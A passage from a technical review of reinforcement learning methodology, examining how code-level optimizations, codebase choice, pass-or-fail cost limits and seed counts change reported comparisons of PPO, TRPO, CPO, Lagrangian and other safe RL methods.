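| Global gradient clipping | Shrinks the combined gradient of both networks if its length exceeds 0.5 |

Value function clipping carries PPO's idea over to the value network. The paper trains that network to minimize the squared error (V − V_targ)², where V is its prediction for a state and V_targ the target computed from the recorded rewards. The code minimizes this instead:

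max[(V − V_targ)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − V_targ)²]

Suppose the old prediction is 10, the target is 12 and ε is 0.2. Once the new prediction passes 10.2, the clipped error stays at (10.2 − 12)² = 3.24. The loss uses the larger of the clipped and unclipped errors, so moving closer to 12 no longer reduces it. If the prediction moves the wrong way, to 9.5, the unclipped error of 6.25 is the larger one, so training still corrects it. Because ε is a fixed amount, the limit is much tighter when rewards total thousands than when they total ten. The effect of value clipping therefore depends on whether the program also scales rewards.

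Reward scaling keeps a running sum R in which older rewards count for less. At each step, the program updates R ← γR + r, where r is the new reward and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. It then divides r by the standard deviation of all values of R so far, including the new one. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1, 3 and 2, R takes the values 1, 3.9 and 5.51. Their standard deviation is 1.87, so the third reward becomes 2/1.87 ≈ 1.07. The program does not subtract the mean, so rewards keep their sign. The same raw reward can be scaled differently later in training, because the standard deviation can change as more values of R are recorded.

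### Matching the code on both sides

Engstrom and colleagues then built the two missing combinations. PPO-M keeps PPO's clipped objective but drops the code-level optimizations, and TRPO+ adds them to TRPO. The researchers trained at least 80 agents for each estimate, on Walker2d, Hopper and Humanoid. The brackets show 95% bootstrap intervals.

| Method | Optimizations | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
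|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3292 [3157, 3426] | 2513 [2391, 2632] | 806 [785, 827] |
| PPO-M | No | 2735 [2602, 2866] | 2142 [2008, 2279] | 674 [656, 695] |
| TRPO | No | 2791 [2709, 2873] | 2043 [1948, 2136] | 586 [576, 596] |
| TRPO+ | Yes | 3050 [2976, 3126] | 2466 [2381, 2549] | 1030 [979, 1083] |

In their published forms, PPO beats TRPO on all three tasks, scoring 806 to 586 on Humanoid. When both have the optimizations, the ranking on Humanoid reverses, with TRPO+ scoring 1030 to PPO's 806. The two are about level on Hopper, and PPO keeps a smaller lead on Walker2d. When neither has the optimizations, PPO-M leads TRPO on Humanoid, and their intervals overlap on the other two tasks.

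Engstrom and colleagues summarize each task with two numbers. The average algorithmic improvement (AAI) is how far the score moves, up or down, when the update rule changes. They measure this with and without the optimizations and keep the larger figure. The average code-level improvement (ACLI) is the larger of the changes in score that the optimizations make in PPO and in TRPO.

For Humanoid, switching the update rule changes the score by |806 − 1030| = 224 with the optimizations and by |674 − 586| = 88 without them. AAI is the larger of the two, 224. Adding the optimizations changes the score by |806 − 674| = 132 for PPO and by |1030 − 586| = 444 for TRPO, so ACLI is 444. The optimizations also have a larger effect than the update rule on Walker2d (557 against 242) and Hopper (421 against 99). Despite their names, neither measure is an average, and neither shows which score was higher.

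The same scores also show how much of PPO's published lead came from code. We can divide the gap in two ways, as in the invented robot example.

| Task | PPO's lead over TRPO | Gain from the optimizations in PPO | Gain from the optimizations in TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 501 | 557 (111% of the lead) | 259 (52%) |
| Hopper | 470 | 371 (79%) | 423 (90%) |
| Humanoid | 220 | 132 (60%) | 444 (202%) |

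A share above 100% means that PPO's update rule lowered the score and the code more than made up for the loss. Code accounts for at least half of the lead in all six cells. On Walker2d, its share could be barely half or more than 100%.

The comparison is itself confounded by unequal tuning. Engstrom and colleagues searched for good hyperparameters for every variant, but they also searched over the optimizations for TRPO+, while PPO kept the Baselines settings. They also gave TRPO+ a schedule that changes the KL limit during training, as a counterpart to PPO's learning rate annealing. Some of TRPO+'s 224-point lead over PPO on Humanoid may come from the extra search. The comparison between PPO-M and PPO is cleaner because PPO got no such search, and the optimizations still account for between 60% and 111% of PPO's lead over TRPO.

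### PPO without clipping

Engstrom and colleagues tested the clipping itself by setting ε to 10³², which turns it off, and searching for the best combination of optimizations. This variant, PPO-NoClip, scored 2867 on Walker2d, 2371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. It beat PPO-M, which has clipping but no optimizations, on every task. It was level with full PPO on Humanoid, slightly behind on Hopper, and 425 points behind on Walker2d, where the intervals do not overlap. Their claim that PPO-NoClip and full PPO differ little is therefore too strong for Walker2d.

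These results seem to contradict the original PPO paper's own test of clipping. Schulman and colleagues ran each version three times on each of seven tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO scored 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping, mainly because the unclipped version did very badly on HalfCheetah. Versions that penalized the KL divergence instead of clipping scored between 0.62 and 0.74.

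The learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. Schulman and colleagues tried several values of ε and of the KL penalty but kept the other hyperparameters fixed, so the unclipped version used a learning rate chosen for the others. When Engstrom and colleagues tuned PPO-NoClip, the best policy learning rate was 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's. Small steps, like clipping, keep the policy close to its predecessor. Clipping may therefore help a great deal at PPO's usual learning rate and much less when the learning rate is tuned without it.

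### Which optimizations matter and what they change

Because their computing power was limited, Engstrom and colleagues tested only the first four optimizations: value clipping, reward scaling, initialization and learning rate annealing. They trained PPO with all 16 combinations of these turned on or off, on Humanoid and Walker2d, using five seeds and a range of learning rates, and kept the learning rate with the best average. This left 80 agents per task, with each optimization on in 40 and off in the other 40. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each had a marked effect on the scores, and the highest scores required all three. Value clipping showed no clear benefit.

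The optimizations also changed how far the policy moved in each update, which TRPO and PPO are supposed to control. On Humanoid, TRPO kept the average KL divergence within its limit, as designed. PPO and PPO-M also kept it low, but with PPO-M it tended to rise throughout training, while with PPO it peaked about halfway and then fell. Both use the same clipped objective, so the difference must come from the optimizations. Annealing is a likely cause because it shrinks the later steps.

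In both PPO variants, the largest probability ratios repeatedly exceeded 1 + ε, the upper limit of the clipping range. At the start of an update, the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective. If the step takes a ratio past 1 + ε, clipping removes the incentive to increase it further but does not bring it back into range.

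A larger study by Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, partly supports these findings. They put more than 50 implementation choices into one codebase and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Starting the policy network's last layer with smaller weights raised the score on Humanoid by 66%, though papers rarely mention this choice. Observation normalization was crucial on every task except Hopper, and value clipping made performance worse. The results for annealing were weaker than those Engstrom and colleagues had found. It helped on four tasks, but by very little except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the gain was 15%.

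The same study is the best evidence for clipping. Andrychowicz and colleagues sampled hyperparameters at random for each of several policy objectives and compared the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best of 20 tries. PPO's objective scored highest on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. The plain policy gradient, which does nothing to keep the new policy near the old one, scored lower than PPO's objective on all five. The result supports limiting the size of updates, and clipping as a good way to do it, but it doesn't show that clipping beats a constraint, because TRPO was not among the objectives.

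### PPO against PPO

The official PPO code has produced very different scores over time. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) traces the history of the code's repository, Baselines, and lists the details needed to reproduce its results: 13 core details, nine for Atari games, nine for robot control, five for networks with memory and one for a special type of action. On the Atari game Breakout, the score was 275 in the PPO paper, 114 in the repository's 2018 benchmark and 409 with its final version from 2020. Scores were similar across libraries that copied the final version closely and varied more among the others.

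The problem persists in widely used software. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained five PPO implementations with the same hyperparameters on 56 Atari games, with five agents per game. Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines outscored a professional human tester in half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15%. Hundal and colleagues suspect serious bugs in those two libraries but did not look for them. Tianshou's own benchmark reports a score of about 400 on Breakout, close to the best libraries, so another explanation may be that its code works well with its own settings and badly with the shared ones.

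The three better implementations performed about equally overall but differed significantly on nine games. With 56 games tested at the 5% level, about three such differences would arise by chance. Hundal and colleagues traced three of the nine differences to episode length. Baselines let episodes run past 108,000 frames, where the other two implementations stopped them. With the same cap, those three differences were no longer significant, and the Baselines score on the game Atlantis fell from about 2.09 million to 850,000, close to the others' 880,000 and 950,000. Matching how the programs clip and average gradients did not remove the discrepancies, so the causes on the remaining six games are unknown.

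Hundal and colleagues also showed that changing the code can overturn a published conclusion. An earlier study had recommended hyperparameter values for the DDPG algorithm. When they repeated three of its experiments with a different implementation, the recommended batch size was still best, but the recommended network size and reward scale no longer outperformed some of the alternatives they had beaten in the original study.

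*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) helps explain why a detail can greatly affect results in one program and have no effect in another. It tests reward scaling on the plain policy gradient. Scaling improved the score when the value network took one or ten training steps per update, but had no significant effect with 100 steps. Scaling apparently helped by compensating for a poorly trained value network.

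Adding the same implementation detail to both methods can still favor one of them. Tanaka and Mahmood added two kinds of normalization inside the networks of PPO and SAC and kept the default hyperparameters. PPO became more consistent or scored higher, while SAC's results mostly varied as much as before or more. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that normalizing the advantages raised PPO's performance but also made it depend more on tuning for each task, so this detail may help less when researchers can do only a little tuning.

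### Whether the details belong to the method

One objection to Engstrom and colleagues is that they split PPO into parts that no user would separate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that "the implementation is part of the algorithm", and on that view PPO beat TRPO fairly, because everything its developers put into it counts as PPO. Some details are also hard to separate from the update rule. TRPO's policy update has no Adam learning rate to anneal, so Engstrom and colleagues had to invent a schedule for the KL limit instead, and someone else might have chosen a different counterpart.

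The objection is sound for someone who has to pick a program. If PPO's package earns more reward than TRPO's, and nobody has packaged TRPO+, PPO is the sensible choice whatever the reason for its lead. PPO's objective also avoids TRPO's heavy computation, an advantage that does not depend on the nine optimizations. The ICLR Blog Track post defends clipping as a way to get similar performance with less computation.

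But if the implementation details are part of the method, the versions of PPO that scored 114 and 409 on Breakout are different algorithms, and anyone claiming that PPO beats TRPO would have to specify which version of each. Counting the details as part of the method also doesn't explain why PPO scored higher, which matters to anyone who wants to build on it. Most of the nine optimizations work with either update rule, and TRPO gained from them on all three tasks. A researcher who copies only the clipped objective into a new safety method should not expect to get PPO's lead over TRPO as well.

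## Safe reinforcement learning: the same algorithms in different codebases

Safe RL methods add a cost limit to algorithms such as PPO and TRPO, so they inherit those algorithms' implementation choices and introduce new ones. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) builds the limit into each policy update. Lagrangian methods subtract the cost from the reward, with a weight that rises while the cost is above the limit. The 2017 paper that introduced CPO found that it kept to limits better than a Lagrangian method, but the Safety Gym study found the opposite two years later. A table published in 2023 helps explain such disagreements because it gives results for the same algorithms in up to three codebases.

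### How CPO and Lagrangian methods work

Both approaches look for the policy π with the highest expected reward J_r among those whose expected cost J_c is within the limit d. CPO extends TRPO, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe how it works in practice. After the current policy has collected data, the program estimates the gradients g and b, the directions in which changing the network's weights raises the reward and the cost fastest. It also estimates c = J_c − d, the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and a matrix H that describes how quickly the KL divergence grows. It then looks for the change in weights x that solves

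maximize gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

The first constraint is a straight-line forecast of the cost after the update, and the second is TRPO's limit on how far the policy may move. If a solution exists, it has the form

x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/μ

where ν is the weight on the cost and μ sets the length of the step. The program computes both from scratch at every update.

Suppose the average cost is 28 and the limit is 25, so c = 3. If the largest permitted step could lower the forecast cost by 5, the program chooses the step that brings the forecast down to 25 and gives up as little reward as possible. If the largest step could lower it by only 2, the problem has no solution, and the program takes a recovery step that reduces the cost and ignores the reward. Either way, the program then runs a line search, which checks and shortens the step as in TRPO but also takes the estimated cost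 into account.

Achiam and colleagues proved that an idealized version of this update keeps the cost at or below

d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest average cost advantage, ignoring its sign, that the new policy has in any state. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.01, the cost could exceed the limit by 14, so the guarantee is weak at these settings. The actual program also relies on the straight-line forecast and on estimates from a limited sample.

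A Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a penalty:

max over π, min over ν ≥ 0: J_r(π) − ν(J_c(π) − d)

The weight ν, called the multiplier, carries over from one update to the next. After each batch of data, the program adjusts it by

ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_c − d))

where α is the multiplier's learning rate. PPO or TRPO then updates the policy, using the reward minus ν times the cost. These combinations are called PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. With α = 0.01 and a limit of 25, a batch with an average cost of 60 raises ν by 0.35, while a batch with a cost of 20 lowers it by only 0.05. The penalty can therefore stay high long after the cost has fallen, and the agent may become too cautious before it becomes reckless again. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, a safe RL benchmark, note that TRPO-Lagrangian has no theoretical guarantee of keeping within the limit.

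### Choices that the formulas leave open

Implementers must choose which cost to compare with the limit. CPO's theory uses the discounted cost, in which later costs count for less, whereas Safety Gym measures the plain total over an episode. If an agent incurs a total cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the discounted cost with γ = 0.99 is only about 2.5. A program that compared the discounted cost with a limit of 25 would not enforce the limit until the true total reached about 250.

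Another choice is whether to rescale the advantages. Many programs divide them by their standard deviation. This doesn't change the direction or length of a TRPO step, because the KL limit sets the length. CPO, however, uses the size of the cost advantages to predict how much a step will lower the cost. If their standard deviation is 2 and the program divides by it, the predicted reduction is half the true one, so CPO may take a step twice as large as it needs. In a Lagrangian method, the same rescaling changes how strongly a given ν penalizes cost.

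The multiplier needs a starting value, a learning rate and an optimizer. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) released SafePO, a library of safe RL algorithms that starts the multiplier at 0.001 and updates it using Adam with a learning rate of 0.035. For TRPO-Lagrangian, *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) used SGD and tried learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. If the first batch has a cost of 60 and the limit is 25, SGD raises the multiplier by 0.035 at the lowest of these rates and by 3.5 at the highest. Adam's first step is about the size of its learning rate, so in SafePO the multiplier would rise by about 0.035 whether the cost was 26 or 60.

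These settings affect safety. Ji and colleagues warn that a high learning rate makes the multiplier oscillate and a low one slows training. Gronauer found that costs oscillated more around the limit when Adam replaced SGD in TRPO-Lagrangian, although a closely related method did better with Adam. When Achiam and colleagues started their Lagrangian baseline's multiplier at 1,000 instead of zero, the agent stayed within the limit on the simpler tasks but could lose much of its reward.

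CPO has settings of its own. Gronauer's line search multiplies the step by 0.8 up to 25 times, so the step can shrink to less than half a percent of its original size. Gronauer also tuned how much the cost advantages rely on recorded costs rather than on a network's predictions of future cost. Two CPO implementations that differ in these settings may not train equally safe agents.

### Opposite findings in 2017 and 2019

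Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that earned reward for running in a circle or collecting apples, and incurred costs for leaving a safe area or touching bombs. The baseline was a Lagrangian method with the same TRPO-style policy updates and a constant learning rate for the multiplier. They ran each method with five or ten seeds. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there without giving up reward, while the baseline often overcorrected or undercorrected.

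Ray and colleagues then compared CPO with PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym. The 18 tasks combined three kinds of robot, three objectives (reaching goals, pressing buttons or pushing a box) and two densities of hazards to avoid. The cost limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, and each method ran with three seeds on every task. The researchers tuned the hyperparameters by hand and cautioned that the results might not show any method at its best. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, scaled so that ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost, scores 1. Excess cost counts only the part above the limit.

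| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either Lagrangian method, but its excess cost was 59% of PPO's, compared with 2–3% for the Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues ranked any agent over the cost limit below any agent within it, so CPO placed below both Lagrangian methods. They concluded that approximation errors kept CPO from fully meeting the limit on virtually all the tasks, which they said contradicted the 2017 result. Rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain the contradiction, because Joshua Achiam worked on both studies.

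The two studies differed in more than their code. Ray and colleagues thought their tasks were harder for CPO than the earlier ones. They also left out cost shaping, which the original CPO used as a safety margin. It adds to the cost an estimate of how likely the agent is to enter an unsafe state soon. The omission probably explains only part of the reversal, because CPO came close to meeting the limits without cost shaping in the 2017 experiments.

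Gronauer points to exploration noise, the random variation in an agent's actions that helps it explore, which can push the agent into a hazard that its intended path would just miss. Gronauer reduced this noise steadily toward zero during training and switched it off for the final test. Gronauer also ran a hyperparameter search for every constrained method on each of 16 tasks, using four seeds per setting and, for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, nine settings each.

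In Gronauer's results, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each kept to the limit on 13 of the 16 tasks without cost shaping. On the ten tasks where both kept to it, TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward on seven, CPO earned more on two, and they tied on one. The Lagrangian method therefore still looks better, but because of its reward rather than its safety. Gronauer considered the noise reduction crucial, though the tasks, simulator and tuning also differed from those in Safety Gym. No single setting worked well on all 16 tasks, and Gronauer warned that testing only one could be misleading.

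### One task in three codebases

Ji and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. To check that SafePO was correct, they compared each algorithm's results in SafePO with its results in two older codebases, Safety Starter Agents, which accompanied Safety Gym, and Gronauer's RL-Safety-Algorithms. Their table covers ten tasks with a cost limit of 25. In four navigation tasks a robot must avoid hazards, and in six velocity tasks it earns reward for moving fast but must respect a speed limit. This section uses their numbers differently, to compare the algorithms with each other within each codebase, and the conclusions from that comparison are not theirs.

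In PointGoal1, a simple robot moves to a series of goals while avoiding dangerous areas. The table gives the final cost divided by the limit, so any value above 1.00 is a violation.

| Method | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 1.10 | 1.99 | 2.05 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.50 | 0.77 | not tested |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

In Safety Starter Agents, PPO-Lagrangian keeps to the cost limit and CPO incurs twice the permitted cost. In SafePO, both exceed the limit, but CPO is safer than PPO-Lagrangian. Moving from Safety Starter Agents to SafePO lowers CPO's cost by 0.89 and raises PPO-Lagrangian's by 0.73. This is an interaction like the one in the invented robot example, but here changing the codebase helps one method and harms the other.

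The reversal is quite uncertain because each method was run with only three seeds. The gap of 0.40 in SafePO is more than two standard errors only if the standard deviation across seeds is below about 0.24, or six units of cost. The gap of 1.22 in Safety Starter Agents is more than two standard errors for standard deviations up to 0.75. The evidence that PPO-Lagrangian is safer in Safety Starter Agents is therefore much stronger than the evidence that CPO is safer in SafePO.

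PointGoal1 is also unusual. In SafePO, CPO looks safer than PPO-Lagrangian on this task, but PPO-Lagrangian looks safer across a larger set of tasks. Ji and colleagues tested SafePO on 40 navigation tasks and reported 20 of them, including PointGoal1, in their main results table. PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost on 13 of the 20, CPO on five, and they tied on two. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit on 14 and CPO on eight.

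### Ten tasks and a misleading ratio

Ji and colleagues summarize each column of their ten-task table by dividing the average reward by the average cost. By this measure, CPO beats TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO but loses to it in the other two codebases. The table below also counts the tasks on which each method stayed within the cost limit and those on which it exceeded the limit by at most 10%.

| Codebase | Method | Reward-to-cost ratio | Tasks with cost up to 1.00 | Tasks with cost up to 1.10 |
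|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO | CPO | 0.56 | 6 | 7 |
| SafePO | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.51 | 5 | 8 |
| Safety Starter Agents | CPO | 0.27 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety Starter Agents | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.40 | 7 | 8 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | CPO | 0.17 | 5 | 6 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.46 | 8 | 9 |

The ratio is a poor measure of performance under a limit. A policy with a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 1.8 has the same ratio as one with a reward of 0.45 and a cost of 0.9, although only the second is within the limit. The ratio also favors policies that are more cautious than the limit requires. If two policies earn the same reward at costs of 0.2 and 0.8, the first has four times the ratio, even though both are within the limit.

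Averaging hides violations as well. CPO in SafePO exceeds the cost limit on all four navigation tasks, but low costs on the velocity tasks bring its average down to 0.90, which looks safe. CPO's lead over TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO depends on a single result, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost of 2.38 on HumanoidVel, in which a two-legged robot has to respect a speed limit. Without that task, TRPO-Lagrangian's ratio rises to 0.57 and CPO's falls to 0.48, so TRPO-Lagrangian leads in all three codebases.

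In all three codebases, CPO exceeded the cost limit on all four navigation tasks and had a higher cost than TRPO-Lagrangian on each task. This supports what Ray and colleagues found about CPO. Their statement that Lagrangian methods more or less reliably enforce the limit is less well supported, because TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within it on three of the four tasks in Safety Starter Agents but only one in SafePO. On the 20 navigation tasks in SafePO's main results table, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO each stayed within the limit on eight.

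### How a pass-or-fail limit magnifies small differences

Trained agents often end up close to the cost limit, because an agent below it can usually earn more reward by taking more risk. On CarGoal1, where a wheeled robot moves between goals, TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost was about 27 in SafePO, 26 in Safety Starter Agents and 23 in RL-Safety-Algorithms. These costs are similar, but only the RL-Safety-Algorithms result is within the limit.

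The same effect explains CPO's lead of six tasks to five in SafePO. TRPO-Lagrangian failed the HalfCheetah velocity task with a cost of 25.23 against a limit of 25. It also failed CarGoal1 and CarButton1 by less than 10%. If the threshold is 1.10 times the limit instead of 1.00, TRPO-Lagrangian leads by eight tasks to seven, and it leads in the other two codebases as well.

Chance alone can produce such reversals. Suppose one method has a true average cost of 24 and another 26, with a limit of 25, and the standard error of each measured average is 3. The first method then has a 63% chance of passing and the second a 37% chance. In about 14% of comparisons, the safer method fails and the other passes. In those cases, a benchmark such as CRAX, which selects the method with the highest reward among those below the limit, would select the wrong method even if the safer one also earned more reward.

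Using a tolerance or reporting each cost with its uncertainty shows whether a ranking depends on near misses. A tolerance doesn't remove the problem, though, because results can fall on either side of 1.10 too. When Ray and colleagues compared averages over many tasks, they accepted a violation "within noise of zero".

The timing of the measurement can also affect the comparison. Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung more widely around the limit during training than CPO's, and spent more time far above and far below it. If the cost is still swinging when training stops, the final value depends partly on the stopping point, unless the researchers smooth the cost curve. PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 1.50 on PointGoal1 may have been recorded at the peak of a swing.

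### Explanations other than the code

The comparison by Ji and colleagues does not isolate the effect of code. Its caption gives the cost limit, ten evaluation rounds and "over 3 seeds", but not confidence intervals, the hyperparameters of the older programs or the version of each task. Safety-Gymnasium uses a newer interface to the physics simulator, and its developers adjusted two of Safety Gym's robots, Point and Car, to stop them oscillating. Each of the four navigation tasks uses one of these robots. If the older programs ran on the original tasks, part of the difference between columns comes from the changes to the robots.

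Unequal tuning is another likely cause. Safety Gym had no velocity tasks, so its developers could not have tuned Safety Starter Agents for them. On HumanoidVel, all three algorithms in that codebase earned 5–7% of PPO's reward, while the same algorithms earned 71–72% in SafePO. Because all three did poorly, the cause is probably something they share, such as the network size or learning rate. Ji and colleagues also had more reason to tune SafePO than the older codebases.

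The disagreement matters despite these weaknesses, because a researcher who needs a CPO baseline normally downloads one of these programs and its default settings. On PointGoal1, a new method with a cost of 1.5 would look safer than CPO from Safety Starter Agents and less safe than CPO from SafePO. The choice of program would decide the result even if the settings caused the difference.

Published work depends on the choice of codebase. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, introduced a method that shows the agent how much of its cost allowance remains, and compared it with CPO and Lagrangian baselines from Safety Starter Agents. They built their own versions of PPO and TRPO on the same code, which makes the comparison with the Lagrangian versions fairer. The comparison with CPO is more sensitive to the choice of codebase, because CPO's average cost over Ji and colleagues'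 ten tasks was 1.73 in Safety Starter Agents and 0.90 in SafePO. Their main argument depends less on the baseline. On a double-pendulum task, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on average, but their costs varied widely and some episodes were about as unsafe as those of an agent trained without a limit.

### FOCOPS and its original code

An algorithm's original code is not always more reliable than a later reimplementation. FOCOPS is a safe RL method that first finds the best constrained update among all policies, including those the network can't represent, and then moves the network toward the result. Ji and colleagues compared their version with the original program. Each cell gives the reward as a share of PPO's, followed by the cost divided by the limit.

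| Task | FOCOPS in SafePO | Original FOCOPS code |
|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.04 / 1.21 | 0.53 / 6.02 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.52 / 0.93 | 0.79 / 2.45 |
| PointButton1 | 0.25 / 1.53 | 0.70 / 3.74 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.56 / 1.32 | 0.81 / 1.53 |

The original code earns more reward and incurs a higher cost than SafePO's version on every navigation task. On CarButton1, its agent incurs six times the permitted cost, while the agent from SafePO's version exceeds the limit by 21% but barely performs the task. On the velocity tasks, the original code stays within the cost limit on all six and earns more reward than SafePO's version on four, while SafePO's version exceeds the limit on one. The original settings may suit tasks with speed limits better than tasks with obstacles.

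The choice of version also affects how FOCOPS compares with other methods. On CarGoal1, SafePO's version of FOCOPS has a lower cost than SafePO's TRPO-Lagrangian (0.93 against 1.09), while the original version has more than twice TRPO-Lagrangian's cost. Both versions exceed the cost limit on three of the four navigation tasks.

Running every method in one codebase removes some of these differences. Zhao and colleagues built eight algorithms, including CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, on the same TRPO code, with the same network size and training procedure. This prevents a better value network or reward scaling from favoring one method, but the programmers still have to choose a learning rate for TRPO-Lagrangian's multiplier and a line search for CPO. An error in one of these parts would affect only one method, and they would not find it just by sharing the rest of the code.

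## Safe reinforcement learning: seed counts and shared hyperparameters in one codebase

For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues rewrote seven safe RL methods in one framework, with the same networks, optimizer and simulator for all, so differences between software libraries can't explain why one method ranks above another. Seeds and hyperparameters can still affect the ranking, and CRAX runs fast enough for researchers to measure the effects of both.

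### What counts as a win

CRAX has eight tasks at three difficulty levels each. In three navigation tasks, a simple robot reaches goals, pushes a block or circles a point while avoiding hazards. In four walking tasks, a robot moves forward under a restriction on its speed, its height or where it puts its feet. In the eighth, Reacher Reach, an arm reaches for a target. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with ten seeds on each task and level, for 500 million steps per run. They also ran ordinary PPO. At each level of each task, the method with the highest average reward among those whose average cost is below 25 wins, so there are 24 wins.

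| Method | How it treats the cost | Wins | Share of results within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Adds a penalty whose weight grows while the cost is too high | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Finds the best constrained update, then moves the network toward it | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Improves reward when the cost is within the limit, and otherwise lowers the cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learns a weight on the cost | 2 | 96% |
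| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-PID | Learns a weight that reacts faster | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Cost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed weight | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent its remaining cost allowance | 1 | 25% |

P3O and FOCOPS have the most wins, and PPO-Lagrangian is the safest method, exceeding the cost limit of 25 only once, at 25.3. Some wins mean little, however. On the hardest version of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot must walk while keeping four feet off the ground, P3O won with a reward of 0.1 because the other safe methods scored 0.0. In five other cases, the winner's reward was less than 5% above the runner-up's. PPO, which ignores the cost, won twice because it stayed below the limit on those two tasks anyway.

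The win counts also depend on how strictly the cost limit is applied. On the easiest version of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian (37.2 against 34.3) but lost because its cost of 25.1 was just over the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian's was 24.9. If the rule allowed costs up to 10% above the limit, four wins would go to a different method, leaving P3O with seven, FOCOPS with six, CRPO with five and PPO-Lagrangian with one.

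P3O's lead also depends on the choice of tasks. Seven of its eight wins came on walking tasks, where FOCOPS won nothing, so FOCOPS might well come first on a benchmark with more navigation tasks. The count of wins leaves out harm during training, which Tomilin and colleagues compared for four methods at the easiest level. P3O exceeded the limit by the most on nearly every task where any of the four exceeded it.

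### How much results vary between seeds

To decide how many seeds to use, Tomilin and colleagues ran all eight methods with 20 seeds on the easiest version of each task. They computed a 95% confidence interval around the average final score and expressed half its width as a percentage of that average. They averaged these percentages over the methods, and over reward and cost. Across the eight tasks, the result was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

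They do not name the formula for the interval, but judging by the numbers, it appears to be Student's t, which widens the interval when there are too few runs to estimate the spread well. If the spread stayed the same, a t interval of 40% at three seeds would shrink to 20% at five, while one based on the normal distribution would shrink only to 31%. The drop from 90% to 40% fits neither formula well, perhaps because two runs give a poor estimate of the spread.

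If these are t intervals, the numbers overstate the benefit of using five seeds. Between two and five seeds, a t interval becomes about seven times narrower, but the standard error of the average falls by only 37%. Most of the narrowing comes from estimating the spread across seeds more precisely. Going from five seeds to 20 would still halve the standard error, so Tomilin and colleagues' remark that additional seeds bring little after five understates the benefit of larger samples.

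The number of seeds needed also depends on the task. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. If two methods each have an interval of 30%, the gap between them has an interval of roughly 40%. P3O won the easiest versions of Spider Lift and Walker Pathway by 7% and 0.5%, so neither win is good evidence that it is the better method there. These percentages are only a rough guide because they grow very large when an average is close to zero. On Spider Lift, where FOCOPS averaged 0.4 points, the interval with two seeds was 382%.

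On Point Push and Reacher Reach, the first three runs agreed by chance, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20.

Other recent work has used fewer seeds. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) used five to compare their new method with 11 others on nine tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's reward was 3,134 ± 92 on a four-legged robot but 607 ± 475 on a one-legged one, so five seeds gave a fairly precise estimate only on the first task.

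CRAX makes it practical to use more seeds because it runs thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues measured peaks of 340,000 to about a million steps per second, compared with 3,000 to 20,000 for Safety-Gymnasium. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed close to a year. One PPO run on Reacher Reach takes 13 minutes. Detecting a gap of half a standard deviation requires 63 seeds per method, which at that speed would take about 27 hours for two methods.

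### When the same settings give different results

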